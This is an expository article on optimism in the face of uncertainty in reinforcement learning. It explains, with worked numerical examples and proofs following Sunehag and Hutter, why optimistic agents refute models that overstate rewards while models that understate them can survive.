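# How optimistic agents refute models that overstate rewards, and why models that understate them can survive

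## Optimism, plausible models and misreported rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from rewards. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward. At first it does not know how much reward most actions bring, and it sees only the reward of the action it took, not the rewards other actions would have brought. It must therefore keep choosing between repeating actions that have brought high rewards and trying actions it knows little about.

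Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a standard answer to that problem. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it, the agent identifies the environments consistent with its data, finds the most favourable among them, and makes the decision that would be best in that environment.

An optimistic agent's errors tend to correct themselves. If the model it acts on overstates the rewards, the agent receives less than it expected and drops the model. Expectations that are too low have no similar correction, because an agent that expects little from an action has no reason to take it and so never learns that it was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the simplest case, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. A few unlucky early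 results can push the estimate for the best action below that of a mediocre one. The agent then always picks the mediocre action and gathers no more data on the best.

The asymmetry matters more when the predictions come from a source with a stake in what the agent does. A *deceptive model* is one whose reward predictions serve to steer the agent towards some further end, either by overstating rewards or by understating them. An optimistic agent tends to discover that overstated predictions are false. Whether it also avoids being steered by understated ones depends on which other models it still considers possible.

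### Histories, models and values

The definitions follow Sunehag and Hutter (2015), *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent picks an action $a$ from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. The *history* $h_t$ is the full record of actions, observations and rewards up to time $t$. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a next action to every possible history. An *environment* assigns to every history and action the next observation and reward or, if the outcome is random, a probability for each possible pair.

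A *model*, written $\nu$, has the same mathematical form as an environment, but it is a hypothesis. It predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any sequence of actions, including sequences that the agent will never carry out. The true environment is $\mu$, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of models with which the agent begins. The *discounted value* of a policy under a model is the total reward that the model predicts for it, with later rewards counting for less:

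$$V^\pi_\nu(h_t)=\mathbb E\left[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots\right]$$

The expectation is taken over what $\nu$ predicts if the agent follows $\pi$ from history $h_t$ onwards. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy that earns the same reward $r$ at every step has the value $r/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a steady reward of 0.6 has the value 6.

A model *overstates* a policy when it predicts more reward than the policy would yield, and *understates* it when it predicts less. The same model can overstate some policies and understate others. Experience tests only a model's *on-policy* predictions, which concern what the agent actually does, and not its *off-policy* predictions, which concern what the agent does not do.

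Each model carries a prior probability $w_\nu$. As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the priors into posterior probabilities:

$$w_\nu(h_t)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h_t)}{\sum_{\nu'\in\mathcal M}w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(h_t)}$$

Here $\nu(h_t)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the observations and rewards in the history, taking the agent's actions as fixed. So if two models make the same predictions about the results of every action the agent takes, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, even if one of them is badly wrong about the actions the agent doesn't take.

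The *plausible set* $\mathcal M_t$ contains the models that the agent has not yet ruled out. To *refute* a model is to remove it from this set. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give two tests. In a deterministic environment, the agent refutes a model after one wrong prediction. In a stochastic environment, observations may never contradict a bad model outright, so the agent compares likelihoods. It refutes a model once the probability that the model gave to the history falls below a fixed fraction $z$ of the highest probability any model gave to it. With $z=0.01$, the agent refutes a model when another model gave the observed history more than 100 times the probability.

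An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, as time passes, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value attainable from its current state, even if that state is poor. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never return to good outcomes. Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper takes from Hutter the example of two actions, one leading to the highest reward for ever and the other to the lowest, with nothing to indicate which is which. No decision rule can guarantee a good result in this case. An agent that falls into the trap is optimal from then on, because every action left to it is equally bad.

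### Four decision rules

The *optimistic agent* searches over models and policies together, takes the pair with the highest predicted value, and follows that policy:

$$(\pi,\nu)\in\arg\max_{\pi,\;\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$$

The *most-probable-model agent* plans with the single model of highest posterior probability (statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori choice, or MAP) as though it were certain:

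$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^\pi_{\hat\nu}(h_t),\qquad \hat\nu=\arg\max_{\nu}w_\nu(h_t)$$

The *Bayes-mixture agent* averages over all the models, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu(h_t)\,V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$$

AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, follows this rule. The *pessimistic agent* judges each policy by the worst value that any plausible model gives it:

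$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$$

Numerical examples from Sunehag and Hutter show how these rules differ and why optimism differs from curiosity. Suppose one option returns a reward between 0.7 and 0.8, and another returns one between 0.2 and 0.85. The optimistic agent picks the second because it could return 0.85. The pessimistic agent picks the first because it returns at least 0.7. A Bayes-mixture agent that treats every value in a range as equally likely and considers only the next reward also picks the first. Now suppose the second option's range is 0 to 0.3. An agent that explores whatever it is most unsure about would pick this option, although its best case is worse than the first option's worst case. The optimistic agent would pick the first. Sunehag and Hutter's general point is that optimistic agents test whether a policy is as good as the models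 predict it might be, but do not test whether something is bad.

Sunehag and Hutter also use betting to defend optimism as a rational attitude. A strictly rational bettor in the Bayesian tradition has one probability for each outcome and accepts a bet when its expected gain is positive. Their rational optimist has a set of probability assignments and accepts a bet when *any* of them makes the expected gain positive; for a pessimist, *all* of them must. Take a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected gain of −0.4 or +0.2, and the reverse bet has +0.4 or −0.2. The optimist will accept either bet, and the pessimist will refuse both. Refusing looks prudent for a single bet, but if only those who bet see how the coin lands, the pessimist never finds out which chance was right, while the optimist risks a small loss and learns.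 The argument depends on having many later bets in which to use that knowledge, so Sunehag and Hutter reserve it for long sequences of decisions.

### Where the principle came from

The usual starting point is the multi-armed bandit, a problem about slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the optimism principle to Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. Lai and Robbins thought clinical trials were a more worthwhile application, with treatments as the arms and patients as the pulls. They measured a rule by its regret, the expected reward lost by not playing the best arm every time. They proved that any rule that does well across all possible payouts must have regret that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays, and they built rules that match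 this lower bound.

Lai and Robbins's 1985 rule uses an upper confidence bound, a value that an arm's true average is unlikely to exceed given the draws so far. The arms take turns challenging a leader, which is the arm with the best estimated average among those with a reasonable share of the plays. The rule plays the challenger if the challenger's upper bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated average, and otherwise plays the leader. An arm with a poor record over very few plays has a high upper bound, so the rule tries it again. Later summaries tend to simplify the rule to playing the arm with the highest upper bound.

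Machine learning researchers took up the idea as a practical trick. In Kaelbling's 1993 interval estimation method, the agent counts the trials and successes of each action, computes a confidence interval for its success rate, and picks the action with the highest upper bound. The 1996 survey, which Kaelbling co-wrote, reports that the method did very well in tests. But it classes optimistic techniques in general as "ad hoc", and warns that a very unlucky run can still leave the best action with too little data, though one can make this risk arbitrarily small.

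Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the principle its best-known form. Their policy UCB1 plays the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar x_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the average reward of arm $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has played it, and $n$ is the number of plays in total. After 100 plays, an arm with 90 of them gets a bonus of about 0.32 and an arm with 10 gets about 0.96. For rewards between 0 and 1, regret under UCB1 stays within a logarithmic bound after any number of plays, where Lai and Robbins had proved this only in the limit and for particular families of payouts. The bonus of a neglected arm also keeps rising, since $n$ grows while $n_j$ stands still. UCB1 therefore returns to every arm sooner or later, and a low estimate never becomes final.

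In the same year, *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) extended optimism to problems with many states, where an action also affects what the agent can do next. An R-max agent starts by planning as if every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state where the maximum reward continues forever. When it tries an action, it updates its model with the reward it received, and after enough visits it replaces the fictitious transition with the transition frequencies it has observed. At any moment, its plan is either close to the best available or likely to take it somewhere it will learn. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved this even for games in which an opponent influences which states the agent reaches, and they presented the proof as the formal justification that the optimistic bias had lacked.

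UCB1 and R-max give every untried option a generous default value, so no option starts out understated. An agent that reasons over a list of whole models has no such default. It can expect no more from an untried action than the most favourable model left on its list predicts. If every model on the list predicts a low reward for an action, even an optimistic agent will expect a low reward.

### Three actions

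A small example illustrates the four rules. An agent repeatedly chooses among actions a, b and c, whose true rewards are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The rewards are deterministic, so one wrong prediction refutes a model. The agent begins with three models.

| Model | Prior | Predicted reward of a | of b | of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Understating | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Overstating | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

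The understating model is wrong only about b, and the overstating model is wrong only about c. The next table shows the reward per step that each agent assigns to the actions, at the start and after it has tried c once and received 0.6.

| Agent | a, b, c at the start | a, b, c after c has paid 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-probable-model | 0.5, 0, 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0.6 |
| Bayes-mixture | 0.5, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 |
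| Pessimistic | 0.5, 0, 0.6 | 0.5, 0, 0.6 |
| Optimistic | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 |

The most-probable-model agent plans with the understating model, which has the largest prior, and chooses c. The reward of 0.6 refutes the overstating model and raises the probability of the understating one from 0.6 to two thirds. The agent therefore keeps choosing c. Both remaining models predict each later reward of 0.6, so the odds between them stay at two to one however long the agent continues.

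The Bayes-mixture agent initially values b at $0.3\times0.9+0.6\times0+0.1\times0.9=0.36$ and c at $0.3\times0.6+0.6\times0.6+0.1\times1.0=0.64$. It also chooses c, which refutes the overstating model. Action b is then worth a third of 0.9, or 0.3, against 0.6 for c, so the agent keeps choosing c.

The pessimistic agent reaches the same result by judging each action by the lowest figure in its column of the models' table. While the understating model survives, the worst case for b is 0, so the agent avoids b and never observes the reward that would refute the model.

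None of these agents ever takes b, so none refutes the understating model. Each gives up 0.3 of reward at every step.

The result for the Bayes-mixture agent needs a qualification. The figures above compare single steps, but an agent that plans further ahead can also count what a trial would teach it. After the first c, one try of b costs it 0.3 in expected immediate reward. If b turns out to pay 0.9 it can stay with b, and if b pays nothing it can go back to c, so from the next step on it expects $\tfrac13\times0.9+\tfrac23\times0.6=0.7$ per step in place of 0.6. The gain outweighs the cost when

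$$0.1\times\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>0.3,$$

that is, when $\gamma$ is above 0.75. A patient Bayes-mixture agent does try b and does refute the understating model. The agent stays with c for ever only if it plans a single step ahead or has a discount factor of 0.75 or less. Sunehag and Hutter regard short planning as the normal condition, because optimising over a very long future is computationally out of reach, and they expect an agent that maximises expected reward over a short horizon to get stuck with poor policies. Patience also has limits that depend on the prior. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent would still refuse b if it gave the understating model more than five sixths of the probability.

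Greater patience does not lead the other two agents to try b. The most-probable-model agent is certain that b gives no reward, so it expects to learn nothing from trying it. For the pessimistic agent, any policy that tries b even once has a lower worst-case value than always choosing c, whatever the discount factor.

The optimistic agent also begins with c, but because the overstating model predicts a reward of 1.0 for it, the highest in the table. It receives 0.6, which refutes that model. The highest remaining prediction is the true model's 0.9 for b. The agent tries b and receives 0.9, which refutes the understating model's prediction of 0. Only the true model is left, so the agent stays with b. It has lost only 0.3 in reward, from choosing c once instead of b. The priors did not affect its choices, so it would have behaved the same way even if the true model's prior had been one in a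 million.

If the true model is removed from the set, the optimistic agent still takes c first, because the overstating model predicts a reward of 1.0. It receives 0.6 and refutes that model as before. Only the understating model remains, and it predicts 0.6 for c and nothing for b, so the agent settles on c and loses 0.3 at every step, as the other agents did. The refuted model's prediction for b was correct, but the agent discarded it along with the wrong prediction for c because it accepts or rejects models whole. An agent that could recombine parts of its models, as Sunehag and Hutter allow in one version of their framework, could have combined the refuted model's figure for b with the remaining model's figure for c and recovered the truth. The guarantees that Sunehag and Hutter prove for refuting agents of this sort assume that the true environment is among the models at the start, which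 is not the case in this variant.

The agent can do well here without the exact truth in the set, though. A third model, added to the two remaining ones, could predict 0.3 for a, 0.9 for b and 0.6 for c. It is false, since a pays 0.5. But once the overstating model has been refuted, the third model gives the agent a reason to try b, and the trial refutes the model that predicted 0 for b. The agent then chooses b forever while holding a model that understates a. The understatement doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because a is worse than b whether it pays 0.3 or 0.5.

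So a model that understates rewards can stay in the plausible set indefinitely. It does no harm as long as a more accurate and more favourable model is also plausible, because the optimistic agent will act on the more favourable one.

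## Proofs that optimistic agents refute overstating models

The optimistic agent with three actions and three models found the best action because the true model was in its set. Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally with any finite set of deterministic models that contains the true one. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of the environment, so rewards can depend on the whole history, and the agent may never meet the same situation twice.

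### The algorithm and the core argument

The agent begins with a finite set $\mathcal M$ of deterministic models and works in a loop:

1. Among the models still in the set, it finds the model $\nu^*$ and the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest predicted value. If several models tie, it takes the one that comes first in a fixed order.
2. It follows $\pi^*$. After every step it removes each model that predicted a different observation or reward from the one it received.
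3. When it has to remove $\nu^*$ itself, it starts again from the top.

The set is finite and no model ever returns to it, so at some point the agent removes a model for the last time. From then on it keeps the same $\nu^*$ and $\pi^*$, and at every later time $t$

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\;\le\;\max_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}\max_\pi V^\pi_\nu(h_t)\;=\;V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h_t)\;=\;V^{\pi^*}_\mu(h_t).$$

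The inequality holds because the true model $\mu$ never makes a wrong prediction, so it stays among the models the agent maximizes over. The first equality follows from how the agent chose $\pi^*$ and $\nu^*$. The second holds because no further observation contradicts $\nu^*$, so the agent gets the rewards that $\nu^*$ predicts for $\pi^*$. The agent therefore gets the best attainable value.

Less formally, the chosen model always predicts at least as much reward as the best policy would really bring. If the agent receives less than predicted, it refutes the model. Otherwise, it is already acting optimally, even if the model is false.

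A model that overstates the reward of a policy the agent does not follow can remain in the set, but the equation shows that no remaining model predicts more for any policy than the agent is already getting. In the three-action example, a model that predicted 0.8 for action a, which pays 0.5, could stay in the set forever, because the agent already gets 0.9 from b. The equation does not limit how far a remaining model can understate the reward of a policy the agent does not follow.

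### Keeping a model or switching

Sunehag and Hutter call this agent conservative because it keeps its model until an observation contradicts it. A liberal agent chooses the most favourable model at every step, so it may switch even when no observation has contradicted its current one.

Geometric discounting keeps an agent that is free to switch plans from stepping back and forth between two rewards and never reaching either. Suppose one model predicts a reward at the end of a corridor to the left, and another predicts an equal reward at the end of an equally long corridor to the right. After one step to the left, the left-hand reward is closer and the right-hand one is further away, so the plan to go left now has the higher value.

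The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose that, after some steps, another remaining model predicts more reward from then on than the agent's current model does. Because that model has not been ruled out, it predicted the same rewards as the agent's model for the steps already taken. At the outset, it would therefore have given a higher value to the plan of taking those steps and then switching than the agent's model gave to the chosen plan. This is impossible, because the agent chose the plan with the highest predicted value. An optimistic choice therefore remains optimistic until an observation contradicts the model, so the conservative agent is one kind of liberal agent.

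The 2012 paper omitted the proof for liberal agents for lack of space, and Sunehag and Hutter supplied it in 2015. They also describe a shortcut, which is to treat a liberal agent as a conservative one that follows a composite model. At each step, the composite behaves like the model the agent is using. An observation contradicts the composite only when it contradicts the model in use, so the composite adds no errors.

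### The error bound

The first theorem says that the agent eventually acts optimally but not how much it loses on the way. A second theorem in the 2012 paper counts the steps at which the agent's value falls more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable from that point. There are at most

$$|\mathcal M|\;\frac{\log\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\gamma-1}$$

of them, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models and the logarithm is natural. With ten models and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 460 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 6,900 at $\gamma=0.99$.

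The factor $|\mathcal M|$ appears because the agent can refute each model only once. The fraction comes from $\ell=\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))/\log\gamma$, the number of steps after which all later rewards together are worth at most $\varepsilon$. If the chosen model predicts the next $\ell$ steps correctly, the agent receives the rewards predicted for those steps, and later rewards can reduce its value by at most $\varepsilon$. Each refuted model can therefore cause a larger shortfall only during the $\ell$ steps before its refutation. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\ell$ is 43.7. Sunehag and Hutter then replace $-\log\gamma$ with the slightly smaller $1-\gamma$, which simplifies the formula and raises the figure to 46.1.

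A model can spoil many steps because it can put its false reward in the future. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 0.3 at every step, which has a value of 3 at $\gamma=0.9$. An overstating model predicts that $n$ steps without reward lead to a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This prediction has a value of $10\times0.9^n$, which is above 3 for $n$ up to 11. The agent may therefore take 11 unrewarded steps before it discovers that the predicted reward is not there. It would ignore a model that put the reward after 12 unrewarded steps. If its alternative had a value of only 0.1, it would accept up to 43 unrewarded steps, which is $\ell$ rounded down.

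The bound rises about fifteenfold from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$. The longer horizon accounts for a factor of ten. The rest comes from a stricter standard, because the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a shortfall of 0.1 is therefore 1% of the maximum at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 0.1% at $\gamma=0.99$.

In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter replaced $|\mathcal M|$ with $|\mathcal M|-1$, since the agent never refutes the true model. That lowers the two figures to about 414 and 6,200. They also cite a 2013 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag that, in general, no agent can avoid a number of errors proportional to the number of models. For example, if only one of ten levers pays and each of ten models predicts a different one, an unlucky agent first pulls the nine that pay nothing, refuting just one model each time.

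The agent often takes far fewer bad steps than the bound allows. In the three-action example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the tighter bound is 92 bad steps, and the agent took one. But the bound doesn't limit when bad steps occur. A model can predict correctly for a million steps and then fail, so the agent can never be sure that it has made its last error. The bound also compares each step with the best outcome the agent can still reach, so it doesn't count what the agent has permanently lost by falling into a trap.

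### Random outcomes

In a stochastic environment, the agent removes models whose likelihood falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest likelihood. With this test, unlike the deterministic one, the agent may remove the true model after an unlucky run of outcomes.

We can find how likely this is by following the ratio $\nu(h_t)/\mu(h_t)$ for one false model $\nu$. The ratio starts at 1. Suppose an action gives reward 1 with true probability 0.6 and reward 0 otherwise, while $\nu$ puts the probability of reward 1 at 0.9. The ratio is multiplied by $0.9/0.6=1.5$ when the reward is 1 and by $0.1/0.4=0.25$ when it is 0, so the expected factor is $0.6\times1.5+0.4\times0.25=1$. The expected factor is 1 for any action, however the agent chose it, because the true probabilities cancel and those of $\nu$ add up to 1. The ratio is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

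Doob's inequality states that a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has a chance of at most $z$ of ever reaching $1/z$. The agent removes the true model only if the ratio for some false model gets that high. There are $|\mathcal M|-1$ false models, and the chance that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{the agent ever removes }\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\ne\mu}P\Big(\sup_t\frac{\nu(h_t)}{\mu(h_t)}\ge\frac1z\Big)\;\le\;z\,(|\mathcal M|-1).$$

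The true model therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-z(|\mathcal M|-1)$. This matches the theorem in the 2012 paper, except that the paper writes the bound as $1-z|\mathcal M-1|$. The last line of the printed proof mistakenly gives $z|\mathcal M-1|$ as the probability that the true model stays, when it bounds the probability that the agent removes it. The 2015 paper repeats this error.

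With ten models and $z=0.01$, the true model stays with probability at least 0.91. The theorem allows any $z$ between 0 and 1, but it guarantees nothing once $z$ reaches $1/(|\mathcal M|-1)$, which is 0.01 for 101 models.

Lowering the threshold requires few extra trials. On average, each trial of the action above raises the logarithm of the odds against $\nu$ by 0.31. At $z=0.01$ the agent needs odds of 100 to 1 to discard $\nu$, which takes about 15 trials. Raising the guarantee for ten models from 91% to 99% requires odds of 900 to 1, which takes about 22 trials. A model that exaggerates only slightly, giving a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.6, stays in the set much longer, for about 850 trials, although the agent also loses less reward each time it acts on that model.

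The rest of the proof follows the deterministic one, with "close" in place of "equal". Each false model's ratio to the true model converges. If the limit is zero, the agent eventually removes the model. If not, a theorem of Hutter's on the merging of opinions shows that the model's predictions about the agent's future approach the true ones. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference $d$ between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Two models at distance $d$ can differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$ in the value they give a policy. So the remaining models eventually nearly agree on the value of the agent's behaviour, and the highest of their predictions is still at least the true optimum. For any $\varepsilon$, the agent is therefore eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value.

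The agent has to be liberal here, because bad luck can make a model less attractive without refuting it. As before, the proof joins the models the agent uses at different steps into one composite. The remaining models agree only about what the agent actually does, and they can disagree without limit about everything else.

The 2012 paper gives no bound on the number of errors in stochastic environments. The 2015 paper gives one, but only for an agent that considers just the next reward ($\gamma=0$) and removes models by a different rule. This agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and compares that prediction with the lowest one any remaining model makes for the same action. If the two differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, at least one must be off by more than $\varepsilon/8$. The agent then records how far the actual reward lies from each prediction, and removes a model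 once its accumulated error is too large to be due to chance. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of errors is at most of order $|\mathcal M|/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerated shortfall $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bound. Sunehag and Hutter conjecture a similar result for agents that look further ahead.

### Rationality, and a use for overstating models

The 2015 paper divides an agent into two parts. A hypothesis-generating function turns the history into a finite set of models, and a decision function picks an action given that set. The decision function is always optimistic, but the hypothesis-generating function can keep a fixed set, remove models, or add new ones. The error bounds depend mainly on the hypothesis-generating function.

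The axioms of rationality apply to the decision function and formalize the betting argument for optimism. A strictly rational bettor can accept one side of a bet exactly when it can reject the other. Together with three milder conditions, such as accepting any bet that is certain to win, this forces it to use a single set of probabilities. An optimist only has to accept the reverse of any bet it rejects, so it may accept both sides. The usual objection is that someone could sell it both sides at a sure loss to the agent. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent never accepts several bets at once.

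The axioms leave the bound unchanged but exclude some agents that reach similar bounds by exploring for its own sake. One is MERL, from the 2013 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, which explores wherever its models disagree most and so removes every false model, whether or not doing so is useful. Sunehag and Hutter want the axioms because an agent can have a low error count without behaving sensibly, as when it destroys itself and so makes no further errors.

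The paper also covers when a Bayes-mixture agent does as well as an optimistic one. Its theorem assumes that the mixture gives the true environment some weight and, from some time on, predicts a value at least as high as the true optimum. Without these conditions the agent can do worse, as in an example with six places in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. The reward is −1 per step in each of the four middle places. At the right end it is 1 per step in one model and −1 in the other. With $\gamma=0.9$, walking to the right end has a value of about 3.1 in the favourable model, so an optimistic agent goes. A Bayes-mixture agent that thinks both models equally likely values the trip at about −1.5, even if it plans to turn back on finding a loss, so it stays at the left end.

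Sunehag and Hutter solve this by adding a third model that predicts a very high reward at the right end. If that model predicts 100 per step and has a probability of just 1%, the expected value of the trip rises to about 5, and the agent sets off. On arrival it refutes the third model and also learns which of the other two was right. An overstating model can therefore be useful to a Bayesian agent, because it leads the agent to test a model that may be understating. The paper's optimistic version of AIXI has a weaker requirement. It uses several mixtures, and at each moment only one of them has to predict a value at least as high as the true optimum.

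### Laws

A bound proportional to the number of models is of little use when there are millions of them. The 2015 paper improves the bound by building models out of laws. A law predicts some features of the next observation and leaves the others open. A set of laws that covers every feature without contradicting itself makes up a model. When a law's prediction fails, the agent discards that law and every model that contains it.

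Suppose the agent observes 20 features, each of which is permanently 0 or 1. There are $2^{20}$ possible environments, just over a million, but only 40 laws, each giving one feature one value. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the number of bad steps is about 48 million if the agent counts whole models. Using laws lowers the bound to about 920, because it replaces $|\mathcal M|-1$ with the number of laws minus the fewest that can make up a complete model, here $40-20=20$.

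Laws also let the agent recombine parts of its models, which it needed to do in the three-action example without the true model. Five laws can replace the two false models: a gives a reward of 0.5, b gives 0, b gives 0.9, c gives 0.6, and c gives 1.0. They combine into four models, one of which is true. The agent tries c, receives 0.6 and discards only the law that c gives 1.0. The law that b gives 0.9 remains, so the agent tries b next and finds the best action.

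The method requires laws that never contradict each other within a model. Otherwise a failed prediction might show only that a particular combination of laws was wrong, so the agent could not discard the law. The 2015 paper proves the result for deterministic laws and leaves random laws to separate work.

### Infinitely many models

The proofs so far rely on the agent running out of models to refute. Some infinite sets are still manageable because finitely many models come close to all the others, a property called compactness. The agent can pick representatives so that every model is near one of them, then run the finite algorithm on the representatives. The number of representatives then replaces $|\mathcal M|$. With three actions whose average rewards can be anywhere between 0 and 1, a grid with 100 values for each action already has a million representatives.

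The 2012 paper measures closeness between models by total variation distance over infinite sequences and gives Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states as an example. But by this measure, two coins with slightly different chances of heads are as far apart as any two models can be, because an infinite run of tosses tells them apart with certainty. The 2015 paper avoids this problem by using the difference in predicted values. Neither paper proves in detail that the finite algorithm works on representatives when outcomes are random, and this step needs care because the true environment will rarely be one of the representatives. The 2012 paper also has a version without representatives, which surrounds the models that pass the likelihood test with a margin that shrinks over time. This version is optimal in the limit with the same probability that the margin keeps the true model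 inside.

For sets with no such structure, Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a strong and a weak standard. An agent meets the strong standard if the value of its behaviour converges to the best attainable, but no deterministic agent can do this in every computable environment. An agent meets the weak standard if the value converges on average over time, so it can keep making bad mistakes forever as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

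*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the result with an infinite list of environments and two actions, α and β. In one environment β is always best, and in each of the others β is best up to some step $k$ and α is best afterwards. To do well in the environment where β is always best, an agent must eventually stop testing α thoroughly. Because the agent is deterministic, one can work out when its last thorough test takes place and choose an environment in which α becomes better after that, so the agent never notices the change. An optimistic agent that kept every environment on its list would make the opposite mistake of testing α forever, because some model would always predict that α has just become better.

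Sunehag and Hutter therefore add models gradually. The agent starts with a few and counts the steps at which its current models disagree about the value of the chosen policy. It adds the next model on the list when that count is below a budget $N(t)$, which grows with time. In deterministic environments, the agent meets the weak standard if the budget grows more slowly than time and the number of added models stays within the budget.

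A slower-growing budget allows fewer disagreements but delays the entry of the true model. With $N(t)=\sqrt t$, the models disagree at no more than about 1,000 of the first million steps. But if the true model is 500th on the list, it cannot enter before about step 250,000, and the agent has no guarantee until then. A logarithmic budget would allow far fewer disagreements, but the 500th model would not enter until about step $10^{217}$. The paper proves that every model eventually enters the set in stochastic environments, but it does not prove that the share of errors shrinks to zero, because nothing limits how long the disagreement over a newly added model can last.

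Later proofs avoid the limit on deterministic agents by using agents that sometimes act at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. It meets the strong standard in all computable probabilistic environments if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a similar result for an agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and picks a random action with a small fixed probability. Because it never stops taking random actions, it can only come within some $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. However, random actions test both low and high predictions, while optimism tests only high ones.

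### Bandits and Markov decision processes

Upper-confidence-bound bandit algorithms limit overstatement in another way. Suppose an arm's true average is $\Delta$ below that of the best arm, and each observed average lies within its bonus of the true one, as it does with high probability. UCB1 then plays the worse arm only while twice that arm's bonus is at least $\Delta$. The bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln n/n_j}$, where $n_j$ is the number of times the arm has been played, so the agent plays the worse arm at most about $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ times in $n$ plays. For $\Delta=0.3$, that is about 820 times in 10,000 plays and about 1,230 times in a million. Each of these plays loses 0.3 in expected reward, so the regret also grows only with the logarithm of $n$. An agent with a finite set of deterministic models stops making such errors altogether, but it also lacks the continuing trials by which UCB1 corrects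 low estimates.

In Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, optimistic agents can learn about each state-action pair separately, much as they can with laws. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are more than $10^{104}$ deterministic tables that list the next state for each pair, but each table has only 80 entries to learn. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that draws several candidates for each entry from the posterior and plans with the most favourable. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it grows with the square root of the number of entries, $SA$, rather than with the number of possible tables.

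*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same tools to keep the true model in the plausible set, in games where players see only part of the situation. Its test keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the best, which amounts to Sunehag and Hutter's threshold with $z=e^{-\beta}$. The paper sets a new $\beta$ for each stage of learning and allows a smaller probability of error at each later stage, so that the true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$.

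*An RL View of OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, applies the gambler's argument to a finite set of $N$ reward models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best-fitting model's total squared error after any of $K$ rounds is at most $8\sigma^2\log(2NK/\delta)$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the feedback. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about $5.5\sigma^2$ to this bound. The bound covers only outputs the system has sampled, so the model can still predict rewards that are far too low or too high for other outputs.

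*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that draw one model at random from the posterior and act on it. Its proof checks candidate models one table row at a time, with a row for each combination of time step, state and action. The chance of wrongly excluding the true model then depends on the size of the table, and the proof doesn't need to add up chances over all possible models.

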